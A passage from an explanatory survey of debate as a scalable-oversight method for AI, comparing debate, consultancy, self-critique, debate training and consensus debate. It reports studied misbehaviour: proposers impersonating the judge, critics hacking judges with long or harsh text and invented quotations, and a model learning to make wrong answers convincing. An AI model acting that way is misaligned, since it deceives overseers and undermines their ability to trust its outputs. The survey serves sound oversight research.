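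Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when judges learn something new from it. The AI judges had probably met most of these facts in training, so the debate could mainly give them reasons to doubt a correct answer. A small model like Gemma may also be unable to distinguish a good argument from one that merely sounds good. The human judges knew little, so they could learn from the much more knowledgeable debaters.

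The researchers also used prompts to give the AI judges false beliefs, which lowered their starting accuracy and left more room for correction. Debate still did little to improve most judges' accuracy. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to abandon it if the debate gave them good enough reasons. A judge that kept its answer may just have been following the first instruction. Rahman and colleagues got better results with AI judges whose prompts described a particular person's background and beliefs. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without such a description.

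### Panels of judges

Several judges might be more reliable than one. Carro and colleagues regrouped their human judges' answers and counted votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before a debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident judges had more weight, those figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Discussing the debate in groups didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

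Panels did not reliably improve the decisions of AI judges with prompted beliefs. Seven judges did no better than three. Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because discussion led panels with a correct majority to abandon the right answer.

After discussion, panels of seven that mixed several models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed panels also had varied personal descriptions in their prompts, so the different models may not explain all of the improvement. Still, copies of one judge seem to share mistakes, just as copies of one debater do.

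### Why judge accuracy can mislead

Judges do poorly after consultancy in nearly all of these experiments, partly because the consultant has to defend a false answer half of the time. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges were right in about 84% of consultancies when the consultant defended the truth and about 37% when it defended a falsehood, for an average of 60%. If the consultant had defended the truth 80% of the time and judges had reacted in the same way, they would have been right about 75% of the time, compared with 70.1% after debates.

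So debate's lead over consultancy depends on an assumption about how often the consultant lies. Letting the consultant choose its answer avoids that assumption, but the score can then reflect how honest and capable the model already is, rather than how well the oversight works. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with OpenTrust, a method in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so OpenTrust would score over 90%, higher than most debates with weak judges, even though it involves no oversight. Its score would fall sharply if the model started to lie.

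Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much a method rewards telling the truth. They compare the score a model earns by arguing for the true answer with the score it earns by arguing for the false one:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here, p(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after the model argues for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after the model argues for that one. The two need not add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. If a judge believes an honest model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is 0 and the model has no reason to be honest.

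In a simultaneous debate between copies, the two conversations are the same one, and the judge reads arguments for both answers. This means p(false) is 1 − p(true), so the score difference rises and falls with judge accuracy. Accuracy is therefore a fair way to compare self-debates, but it is misleading when comparing debate with a method in which the judge hears only one side.

We can roughly compare debate and consultancy using the figures from Rahman and colleagues if we treat the share of judges who sided with an answer as a probability. The difference in log probability is log(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85, for debate and log(0.84/0.63), or about 0.29, for consultancy. Debate still does clearly better, and this time the result does not depend on how often the consultant lies. In their own small test, on 100 mathematics problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues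 also found that debate rewarded honesty more than any other method they tried. Consultancy did worse than scoring the model by whether it agreed with the judge's unaided opinion.

The measure is limited because researchers have to tell the model which answer to defend, and they assume that a model told to lie argues as one that chose to lie would. A score difference also measures an incentive to tell the truth, which cannot help a model that sincerely believes a wrong answer.

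### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues designed their experiments in May 2026 to be closer to how a developer might use debate. One copy of a model, the proposer, solved a problem, and a second copy, the critic, read the solution and said whether it agreed. Neither was assigned an answer. Both then wrote two rounds of speeches. The judge, a smaller or older model from the same family, saw the problem, the solution and the debate, and labelled the solution correct or incorrect. The baseline was open consultancy on the same solutions.

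The tasks were 976 programming problems, with hidden tests to check the solutions, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. Because most solutions were correct, a judge could look accurate by approving everything. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, which is the average of one score for correct solutions and one for incorrect solutions. Each score combines the share of the judge's labels of that kind that are right with the share of solutions of that kind that the judge finds. If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves all of them is right 74% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 0.43.

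The table gives debate's gain in macro-F1 over open consultancy, in points out of 100. It also shows how often the judge had done its own checking when it reached a correct verdict, and what share of the proposer's wrong solutions the critic approved, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate | Wrong solutions the critic approved |
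|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% | 37% |

Debate clearly helped on the first three pairings and made no significant difference on the other two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the large Qwen pairing shrank to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable figure. Judges still did worse than with debate when a second consultant replaced the critic, so extra text alone does not explain the gain. On the pairings where debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions and rarely made them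 reject correct ones.

### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues found that the successful pairings were those in which the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check.

Every model in the study was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including the two whose debates didn't help, so that ability doesn't explain why only some debates helped. Whether debate helped depended on whether the critic checked solutions better than the judge did. In the gpt-oss pairing the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the small Qwen pairing it was less than a point better.

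One programming problem illustrates both conditions. The program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, or report that no such tree exists. A tree of three nodes has a total of at least 5, but the program rejected only totals below 3. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge constructed its own failing case and rejected the program.

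In a debate between copies of gpt-oss, the critic correctly warned that a program would fail when the input was zero. The judge wrote a table claiming that the program had a special rule for zero, which it didn't, and approved the program with 99% confidence. When a critic took part, this judge usually summarised the arguments instead of testing them. Claude Opus read the transcripts and labelled what the judge did. Nobody has checked those labels against human ones, but a drop from 82% to 31% is too large to be noise. Because there were only five pairings, the two conditions are still a hypothesis, though a well-supported one.

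A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit of the full debate. When the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first statement, macro-F1 was about the same as after the full debate, and on the three successful pairings 94% to 99% of the verdicts were identical. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues also found little value in extra rounds. This does not refute the theory behind longer debates, which concerns problems too large for a judge to check in one step, whereas a judge can test a short program on a bad input as soon as somebody names one.

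The advantage also depends on the judge being weaker than the debaters. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the debaters' own 122-billion-parameter model, accuracy after debate barely changed, but accuracy without a critic rose substantially. The gain from debate therefore fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler prompt, it fell to 1.9 points, which was not significant. Self-debate is therefore unlikely to help much when the same model is also the judge.

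### The errors that a second copy approves

The last column of the table measures shared error in a working self-debate. Even the best critic approved more than a fifth of its own model's wrong solutions, and two critics approved over half. When a critic missed an error, it had nearly always accepted the proposer's way of looking at the problem. On the puzzles, for example, the critic adopted the proposer's mistaken rule and confirmed that the grid obeyed it. In a pilot on olympiad mathematics, a proposer's answer of 300 to a question about handing out candies differed from the official answer, but the critic declared the derivation sound.

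The judge seldom caught mistakes that the critic missed. In the successful pairings, judges who saw a critic scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1. Gemini 3 Flash approved wrong solutions on 8.3% of puzzles after a debate, the same share as the critic. Debate thus raised the judge only to the accuracy that the stronger model reached when asked to check a solution. Those checks were closer to the truth than the model's first proposals, but they still contained many of the same mistakes.

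In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post on the same project, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) think the judges probably accepted what the critic said without checking it much of the time, despite prompts to verify everything. For the large Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of the drop is because critics tend to be wrong about harder problems.

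The post adds results for mathematics, where debate beat open consultancy on two of three pairings, but part of that gain came from a weak baseline. On the gpt-oss pairing, macro-F1 was 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after a consultancy, but 0.750 when the judge saw the solution alone. The proposer's defence had misled the judge, and the critic only corrected for this. The gains on code and puzzles are more convincing because debate on the three successful pairings also beat showing the judge the solution alone.

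### Is it still a debate?

In the comments under the post, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments questioned whether a critic that may agree is an adversary. The researcher thought the setup sounded like "a scaffolded grader", meaning an ordinary evaluation with an extra step, and that research on scalable oversight should test debaters with truly opposed goals. The researcher also worried that macro-F1 favours debate because it penalises judges who approve most solutions, which judges tend to do after a consultancy.

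Elasky and colleagues answered the second point with new calculations. On plain accuracy, debate still led by 7.6 to 10.9 points on the three successful pairings but had no significant lead on the other two. They conceded the first point, that their debates were not adversarial, and said they had chosen the format because it made for the fairest comparison with open consultancy.

Letting the critic agree does have a practical advantage, because a critic that always has to object can't tell the judge which solutions to trust. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, can solve only 29% of the puzzles, and it often rejected correct solutions that it couldn't work out. After reading the critic's opinion, it accepted 33 percentage points more of the correct solutions, but also 8.5 points more of the wrong ones.

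However, an experiment with cooperative copies cannot show how well the method would work if one copy were trying to deceive the judge. Elasky and colleagues plan to train models both with strictly opposed rewards and with a scheme suited to their own format. Under the second, the proposer and critic earn nothing by agreeing, and both lose if they agree on a wrong answer. This penalty is meant to stop the copies from approving each other's work, but it works only if somebody notices that the answer is wrong. A judge that follows the critic as closely as these judges did would usually miss the error.

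## What happens when one model is trained to win from both sides?

Prompting a model to debate tests abilities it already has, while training it on the judge's verdicts changes them. The critic may get better at finding real mistakes, or only at swaying the judge. In training runs at Google DeepMind in 2026, the model's answers became slightly more accurate than those of a model trained on the judge's approval alone, and they stayed accurate for longer, but the critic learned to attack right and wrong answers alike.

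### Early training runs

In 2023, Anthropic reported an attempt to train a version of Claude 2 to debate. The model was given a question about a story that the judge could not read, and it wrote one argument for each of two answers. Neither argument responded to the other. The reward for each argument was the judge's score for its answer minus the score for the opposing answer. The researchers also trained the judge on the correct answers. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, compared with about 67% for a judge that saw no arguments. Stronger debaters did not clearly make judges more accurate, so the gain probably came from training the judge.

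A year later, Arnesen and colleagues got a clearer result with a judge that stayed fixed while the debaters trained. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved, while training consultants brought no such gain. But rebuttal seems to have contributed little, since the judge, averaged over training, was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after a double consultancy, where neither side reads the other's case. Training mainly changed how the debaters used evidence. After training, they quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultants quoted fewer. The debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with a different one (a correlation of 0.98 between their win rates). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned the quirks of one judge.

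In both experiments, the researchers hid the story from the judge and assigned the answers, so training could improve only the arguments. In more recent experiments, the proposer works out its own answer, and researchers measure whether training makes that answer more accurate.

### One training step

For their 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in a well-known American mathematics competition. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each training debate goes as follows:

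1. The model receives a problem and the proposer's prompt. It reasons privately and then writes a solution for the others to read.
2. The same model, with the critic's prompt, receives the problem and the written solution. It also reasons privately, and then writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
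4. As in the first section's example, the votes split the reward into r for the proposer and 1 − r for the critic. Either role loses reward for breaking the formatting rules, and the critic also loses some for writing too much.
5. The training algorithm makes the texts that earned more reward more likely in future, in both roles. The judge never changes.

A verdict comes only at the end of a debate, so the algorithm has to isolate the effect of a single turn. It picks one turn at random, keeps the earlier text fixed and has the model write several versions of that turn. It then continues each version to a verdict. If the chosen turn is a critique, the model writes several critiques of the same solution and learns from the ones that take the most votes away from the proposer. Because the turn is picked at random, about half of the training goes to each role.

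After training, developers would use only the proposer's first answer, so Kenton and colleagues don't mind if the critic lies, as long as the proposer's answers improve. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible whether or not it is right. Their aim is more modest than that of Irving and colleagues, who hoped in 2018 that both players would end up telling the truth.

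### Accuracy with and without a critic

The judge could solve about two-thirds of the test problems by itself. The model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so a weaker model was supervising a stronger one for most of the training. Kenton and colleagues compared three sources of reward:

| Source of the proposer's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
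| Judge who reads only the solution (RLAIF) | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique (debate) | 4 | 74.7% |
| Automatic checker with the correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and the ceiling, but the absolute gain is only 2 points, and the ceiling comes from a single run. The researchers calculate a 99.9% probability that debate really had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

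After the peak, accuracy fell with RLAIF as training continued but stayed near its highest level with debate. This matters more than the 2-point difference at the peak, because a developer who had no correct answers to check against could not tell when to stop training.

To track the judge's reliability, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It equals 1 if the judge accepts every correct solution and no wrong ones, and 0 if its verdicts have no relation to correctness:

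MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts. TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct solutions that it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 60 of these and 10 of the wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.52. If the model learns to make almost anything look convincing, the judge might accept 69 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones. The model's average reward would rise from 0.70 to 0.96 even though its solutions were no better, and the MCC would fall to 0.20.

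This is roughly what happened with RLAIF, where the judge's MCC fell steadily while the reward rose. With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, but this may be partly because the model learned more slowly and so took longer to find the judge's weaknesses. The researchers made the debate runs learn in steps a quarter of the usual size to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions.

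### How the two roles tried to win

Without a critic, the proposer learned to write comments in its solutions as if it were the judge or an approving reviewer. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The proposer also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

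With a critic, the proposer stopped using most of these tricks, although it still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic often convinced the judge by pointing out steps that the proposer had skipped or not justified. It also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number could be complex. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight verdicts but rarely a majority. Training led to the same behaviour whether the critic was prompted to confirm correct solutions or to attack every solution.

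The critic behaved this well only because of a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge was biased toward long texts. The proposer's accuracy collapsed as a result. This is judge hacking, which means winning the judge's approval by exploiting its weaknesses instead of being right. The researchers then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. At 150, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and could occasionally dominate, but the proposer's accuracy held.

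Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restricts the players. The critic has an advantage because it can tailor its attack to a solution it has already read, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack. The word limit reduces this advantage, but a critic with 100 words may not be able to explain a subtle error to a weak judge.

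The trained critic's objections also reveal little about what the model believes. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for correctly labelling solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so reasonably well. The model could therefore recognise many correct solutions, but in a debate it got no reward for admitting that a solution was correct. When the researchers instead rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

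Kenton and colleagues did not find the cycle between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had feared. They looked for it by matching each version of the proposer against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic. The proposer improved until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%, with no clear cycles afterwards. But the versions they compared were only 5% of training apart, so they could have missed a slower cycle.

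### Weaker judges and misleading prompts

An extra round of debate helped when the judge was very weak. The researchers turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, so it could hardly solve the problems on its own. Its reliability then declined fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and most slowly when the proposer could also reply to the critique. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With the reply, it nearly matched the accuracy achieved with the normal judge and a critique alone. In preliminary runs, the extra round did not help the normal judge, which fits the results from prompted debates.

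In debates before the weak judge, the critic bluffed by making up quotations from the solution or falsely accusing the proposer of misreading the problem. The proposer replied in capital letters with accusations of its own. Even so, the judge seemed to pay more attention to mathematical detail after reading both sides than after reading only the critique. Letting the other side reply may limit the damage from bluffing, even if neither side becomes more honest.

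Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the rewards could overcome bad instructions. They told some proposers to give wrong answers, which made them much less accurate at first. After roughly a fifth of the training, these proposers had learned to ignore the instruction, and they later reached about the same peak accuracy as proposers with normal prompts. This happened with and without a critic, but the judge stayed reliable for longer when there was a critic.

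In one variant, the researchers gave the weak judge a critic that was also instructed to mislead. That critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing it. The proposer's accuracy still rose about as much as with a normal critic. The researchers call the whole test relatively mild. They did not test whether debate training could also correct a model that had learned to mislead in earlier training.

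### One set of weights for two roles

In further preliminary runs, the critic was an outside model that did not learn during training. The results were about the same as with RLAIF or worse, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Their explanation of judge hacking may apply here too. They suspect that hard training against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will end up exploiting its flaws. An unchanging judge and critic together form such a source, whereas in self-play the critic changes whenever the model does.

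That is an argument for a critic that learns, which need not be the same model as the proposer. A second model with its own weights could learn alongside the proposer, though it would double the memory needed for weights. Separate weights would avoid one drawback of sharing them, since an update that improves a shared model's critiques may make its solutions worse, or vice versa. Kenton and colleagues list this interference as a possible drawback but did not measure it.

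Separate weights are not a cure for failed training either, since the two players in the failed runs by Guan and Hou had them.

Debate training also stopped improving short of the ceiling, and Kenton and colleagues don't know why. Shared errors may be part of the reason, because the critic wouldn't challenge a mistake that the model makes in both roles. The experiment didn't distinguish these cases from ones where the critic saw the mistake but failed to convince the judge.

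### A critic that rejects everything

A concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss had a similar design, but its critic overwhelmed the judge. The debaters were copies of an open Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They debated problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition math problems. The critic spoke once in one version of the experiment, and in another it spoke again after the proposer's reply and had the last word.

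The proposer's accuracy rose in both versions, ending higher than without a critic but lower than with rewards based on the correct answers. But in the longer version, the judge began to reject far more correct solutions after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to use harsh language to call every solution incomplete or wrong. It would even agree with a solution in its first turn and then denounce it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

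The proposer kept improving even as the judge got worse because the training algorithm compares several solutions to the same problem, so the judge only has to reject wrong solutions more often than correct ones. If a judge rejects 90% of correct solutions and 98% of wrong ones, a correct solution still earns five times as much reward on average.

Differences in the set-up probably explain much of the contrast with the DeepMind runs. The Qwen critic could write up to 768 tokens (word fragments) per turn, several times DeepMind's limit, and it faced a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems, and that the researchers had held it back by limiting how long it could reason. Some of the improvement may therefore have been the model regaining an ability it already had. The accuracy results also come from a single random seed. Still,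 DeepMind's critic also hacked the judge until the researchers limited how much it could write.

### Adding a critic and improving it

After a full training run, it is hard to tell whether the gain comes from having a critic at all or from the critic's training. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, separated the two using best-of-n selection, a substitute for training that needs less compute. A model writes many answers, n of them are drawn at random, and the one the judge rates highest stands in for a trained model's answer.

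For each question, the researchers collected 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 replies to every critique, which took about 52,500 calls to the model. They ranked the 50 solutions by the judge's score, from 1 for the worst to 50 for the best. If the draws can repeat, the chance of ending up with the solution ranked k is

(k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ

With one draw, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being chosen, the same as any other solution. With ten draws, its chance is about 18%. The researchers could strengthen this selection separately for the proposer and the critic, because they reversed the ranking for critiques, preferring the critique that hurt the proposer most.

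In the main experiments, copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 debated 28 questions on programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, and a weaker open model judged the debates. On the programming questions, solutions selected only for the judge's approval won more often but were less accurate. Adding an ordinary critique removed this effect. Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference on any of the three tasks.

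A reply from the proposer raised accuracy on the programs and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. To test whether the benefit came only from the extra text, the researchers gave the proposer an equivalent amount of additional reasoning. Debate still did better on the programs and puzzles, but the extra reasoning did better on the proofs.

An untrained critic may protect a judge from the best of ten draws and still fail against long training, which would reconcile these results with DeepMind's apparently conflicting finding that a fixed critic is not good enough. Best-of-n selection works on one question at a time, so it cannot discover a trick that works on all of them, such as impersonating the judge. The critics were also at a disadvantage in this comparison because they had no private reasoning. They often raised and withdrew several objections before finding a real flaw, which gave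 the judge reason to distrust them. Arcadia Alignment considers it unresolved whether improving the critic helps, because the measurements grew noisier as the selection of critiques became stricter.

### A model that judges itself

A model has the most room to fool its judge on tasks it usually gets wrong. The worst a judge can do is approve every answer, so the gap between its approval rate and the model's true accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. In Zhou's experiment, a model trained on its own verdicts, with no opponent. Its accuracy was about 21%, which put the limit at about 79 percentage points, and the gap came within 6 points of that. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy was about 84% and the limit was only 16 points. DeepMind's model was right about three-quarters of the time, which left room for a gap of about 25 points.

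The model's mistakes also became more convincing to models that had no part in the training. Gemma 3 12B accepted 76% of the wrong answers before the last round of training and 92% after it, while Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose from 48% to 57%. A panel of three models from different families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree to accept an answer. The problem got worse when Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward.

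Making the judge solve the problem first worked, as in Zhou's test of self-review. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake, so it cannot approve wrong answers more often than it gets those problems wrong itself. When Zhou trained the model on this judge's verdicts, the judge approved none of about 380 wrong answers in the check afterwards. The model did not become more accurate, but it no longer learned to deceive.

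Having the judge write its own solution first only helps if the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, it made a judge with 1.7 billion parameters worse, because most of the judge's solutions were wrong. So this remedy offers little when the supervisor is much weaker than the model. The critic is as capable as the proposer, so it could solve the problem itself before reading the proposer's solution. That might keep the critic from following the proposer's reasoning, but it would still miss any mistake that both copies make independently.

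### Training a model to weigh its own objections

A model that argues both sides can also be trained to act as the judge. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) had one model answer a question, argue against its own answer in a separate context, and then rule on the objection before giving a final answer. They rewarded the model by comparing its answers and its ruling with the known correct answer, so it couldn't earn reward by fooling a judge. They didn't reward the objection itself.

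The model earned 1 point for a correct first answer, normally 1 more for a correct final answer, and 0.4 for ruling correctly on the objection. It lost 0.5 points if it abandoned a correct answer or rejected a correct objection. A model that kept a correct answer against a false objection would earn 2.4 points, compared with 0.5 if it gave in.

Before training, the models gave in too easily. Abbasloo and Cheng challenged them with answers from 17 sources, mostly other models. When the first answer was right and the challenge wrong, Qwen3-8B ended on the correct answer 53.3% of the time. When the challenge was right, it ended on the correct answer 84.1% of the time. Training raised the first figure to 88.9% but lowered the second to 53.3%, so the model became much better at defending correct answers and considerably worse at accepting valid corrections.

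To check that this was more than stubbornness, the researchers divided the odds that the model kept a right answer by the odds that it kept a wrong one. A stubborn model that kept right and wrong answers equally often would score 1. Qwen3-8B scored 6.0 before training and 9.1 after it, so it had also become better at telling good challenges from bad ones.

The model's accuracy after arguing with itself rose by 5.9 points across nine benchmarks. When a larger model, Qwen3-14B, supplied the objections during training, the gain was 5.1 points, so a stronger opponent brought no advantage. Objections unrelated to the answer still produced a gain of 2.7 points. Part of the benefit evidently comes from practice in being challenged, regardless of the objection's content.

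The model in this experiment improved by arguing against itself, even though it was not rewarded for winning as the critic. DeepMind's runs suggest that the critic has to learn when the judge can be fooled. Abbasloo and Cheng didn't need the critic to learn this because their rewards depended on correct answers, and a persuasive objection cannot change which answer is correct. Their method can teach a model to use what it knows more reliably, but it cannot supervise a model on questions whose answers nobody knows.

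### Questions without an answer key

Kenton and colleagues withheld the correct answers to the math problems from training, but used them to track accuracy and the judge's reliability. They found that accuracy collapsed without a word limit and held with one. A developer training a model to write policy advice would not have these measurements. They would see the critic winning more and more often, and might conclude that it was finding more mistakes.

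The judge's task would be harder as well. A judge can check a disputed step in mathematics by calculation, but in an argument about values, or about which of two research plans is more promising, it may have to rely on how persuasive each side sounds. On the other hand, the mathematics experiments scored only the final answer, so a judge that spots a flaw in the reasoning may still have to solve the whole problem to know whether the answer is wrong. A critic that points to one flaw might be more useful if the judge assessed the quality of the argument directly.

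Judge hacking may also carry over to new problems more easily than skill does. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, gains in convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than gains in solving them correctly. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. Training on a few tasks where the judge is easy to fool could therefore teach a model to fool the judge on other tasks too.

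For tasks without clear answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest training small models with a small judge and treating the verdicts of a more powerful judge, which is kept out of the training, as the correct answers. This would reveal tricks that work only on the small judge. It would not reveal mistakes that both judges make, so a bad essay that both rated highly would count as a success.

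## Do two different models check each other better than two copies?

Replacing one copy with a different model helps mainly when the new model is better at the task. In that case, asking the better model alone could often work as well. Most direct comparisons between mixed teams and teams of copies come from consensus debate, in which models read one another's answers, revise their own and usually vote, with no separate judge.

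Some of this evidence applies to judged debate, because shared errors go unchallenged in both formats. But models in a consensus debate can concede without penalty, so when copies persuade each other to agree, we learn little about how copies with assigned sides would behave. A judge can also examine the reasons for each answer instead of just counting votes.

### Discussing or just voting

Du and colleagues proposed consensus debate in 2023 and found that it made copies of a model more accurate without further training. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested this method and four later ones with four models on nine benchmarks. None of the five methods beat a single model reasoning step by step in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

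One of these methods, Multi-Persona, is close to a judged self-debate. One agent argues for an answer, another argues against it, and a judging agent decides. With GPT-4o-mini in every role, it solved 51.9% of problems from the MATH benchmark, while one copy reasoning step by step solved 72.9%. Earlier experiments found little benefit from self-debate when the judge was the same model as the debaters, but here it lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points.

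*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of discussion from the effect of having several answers. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks, and the study compared an immediate majority vote with several forms of discussion. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for one copy, 76.9% for the immediate vote and 73.8% for the best form of discussion. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. Discussion scored higher than the vote on some benchmarks, such as common-sense questions with Qwen, but it takes more computation, since the vote uses only the answers the copies give before they read one another's.

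Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, collected 474 comparisons from eight studies in which the baseline either drew several answers from a model or had a matched budget. The systems of communicating agents did no better than the baseline in 74% of the comparisons and were 4.2 percentage points less accurate on average. Most of these studies were designed to question multi-agent methods, so the sample is probably biased against discussion.

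Most of the copies may also start with the same wrong answer. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) cites Estornell and Liu (2024), who found that debates among similar models can settle on a view that most of them already share. Choi and colleagues point to earlier evidence that this happens even when the majority view is a common misconception.

### Why discussion may leave accuracy unchanged

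Choi and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. They model a copy's belief in the correct answer as a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

In their model, each agent gives every possible answer a weight and chooses answers in proportion to the weights. Let A be the total weight and p the correct answer's share of it. In each round, the agent reads n answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears. If all the agents have the same belief p, the agent can expect np of the n answers to be correct. Its expected new belief is therefore

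(pA + np) / (A + n) = p

Suppose five copies each give the correct answer a weight of 3 and a wrong answer a weight of 2, so p is 0.6. If three of the five answers are correct, the new weights are 6 and 4, and the belief is still 0.6. If all five are correct, the belief rises to 0.8, and if all five are wrong, it falls to 0.3. The average belief over all possible outcomes stays at 0.6.

Discussion can even make the final vote slightly worse. A majority vote of these five copies is right 68.3% of the time before any discussion, but only 66.7% of the time after one round. By then all five copies have read the same answers, so if too many of those answers happen to be wrong, they pull every vote in the wrong direction.

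The argument depends on strong assumptions. The agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a proof has no more influence than a guess. An agent's belief must also equal the average belief of the agents it reads, as it does for copies that all read one another. In a mixed team, individual beliefs can change. If every agent reads every other and all have the same total weight, the weaker agents rise toward the group's average and the stronger ones fall toward it. The expected average still doesn't change, so the weaker agents gain only what the stronger ones lose.

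Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of individual copies stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the model predicts. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this result with a proof by Hu and colleagues (2025), who start from different assumptions. They treat discussion as inference about an underlying concept and prove that it beats a majority vote under certain conditions.

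Discussion raises accuracy if correct answers have more influence than wrong ones. When Choi and colleagues used the answer key to freeze each copy's answer as soon as it was correct, Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. Without an answer key, agents might use confidence instead. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected accuracy rises if agents give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more likely to be right. Starting with more varied answers also improves the chance of success, but it does not change the neutral drift that follows.

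However, the debates in which both copies expected to win suggest that models' stated confidence is a weak guide. A judge could do better by examining their reasons, because a correct answer often has a reason that holds up when checked. The martingale argument does not rule this out, since it leaves out reasons and judges.

### Ten copies together and ten copies alone

*The Cost of Consensus* tests what copies of a model gain from reading one another's answers. In one condition, ten copies answered a question, then revised their answers twice after reading the other nine. In the other, each copy reread only its own answer before revising. Both conditions ended with a vote. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which puts unusually large numbers into school math problems, and from difficult subjects in MMLU. Agreement in the table is the share of copies that gave the most common answer.

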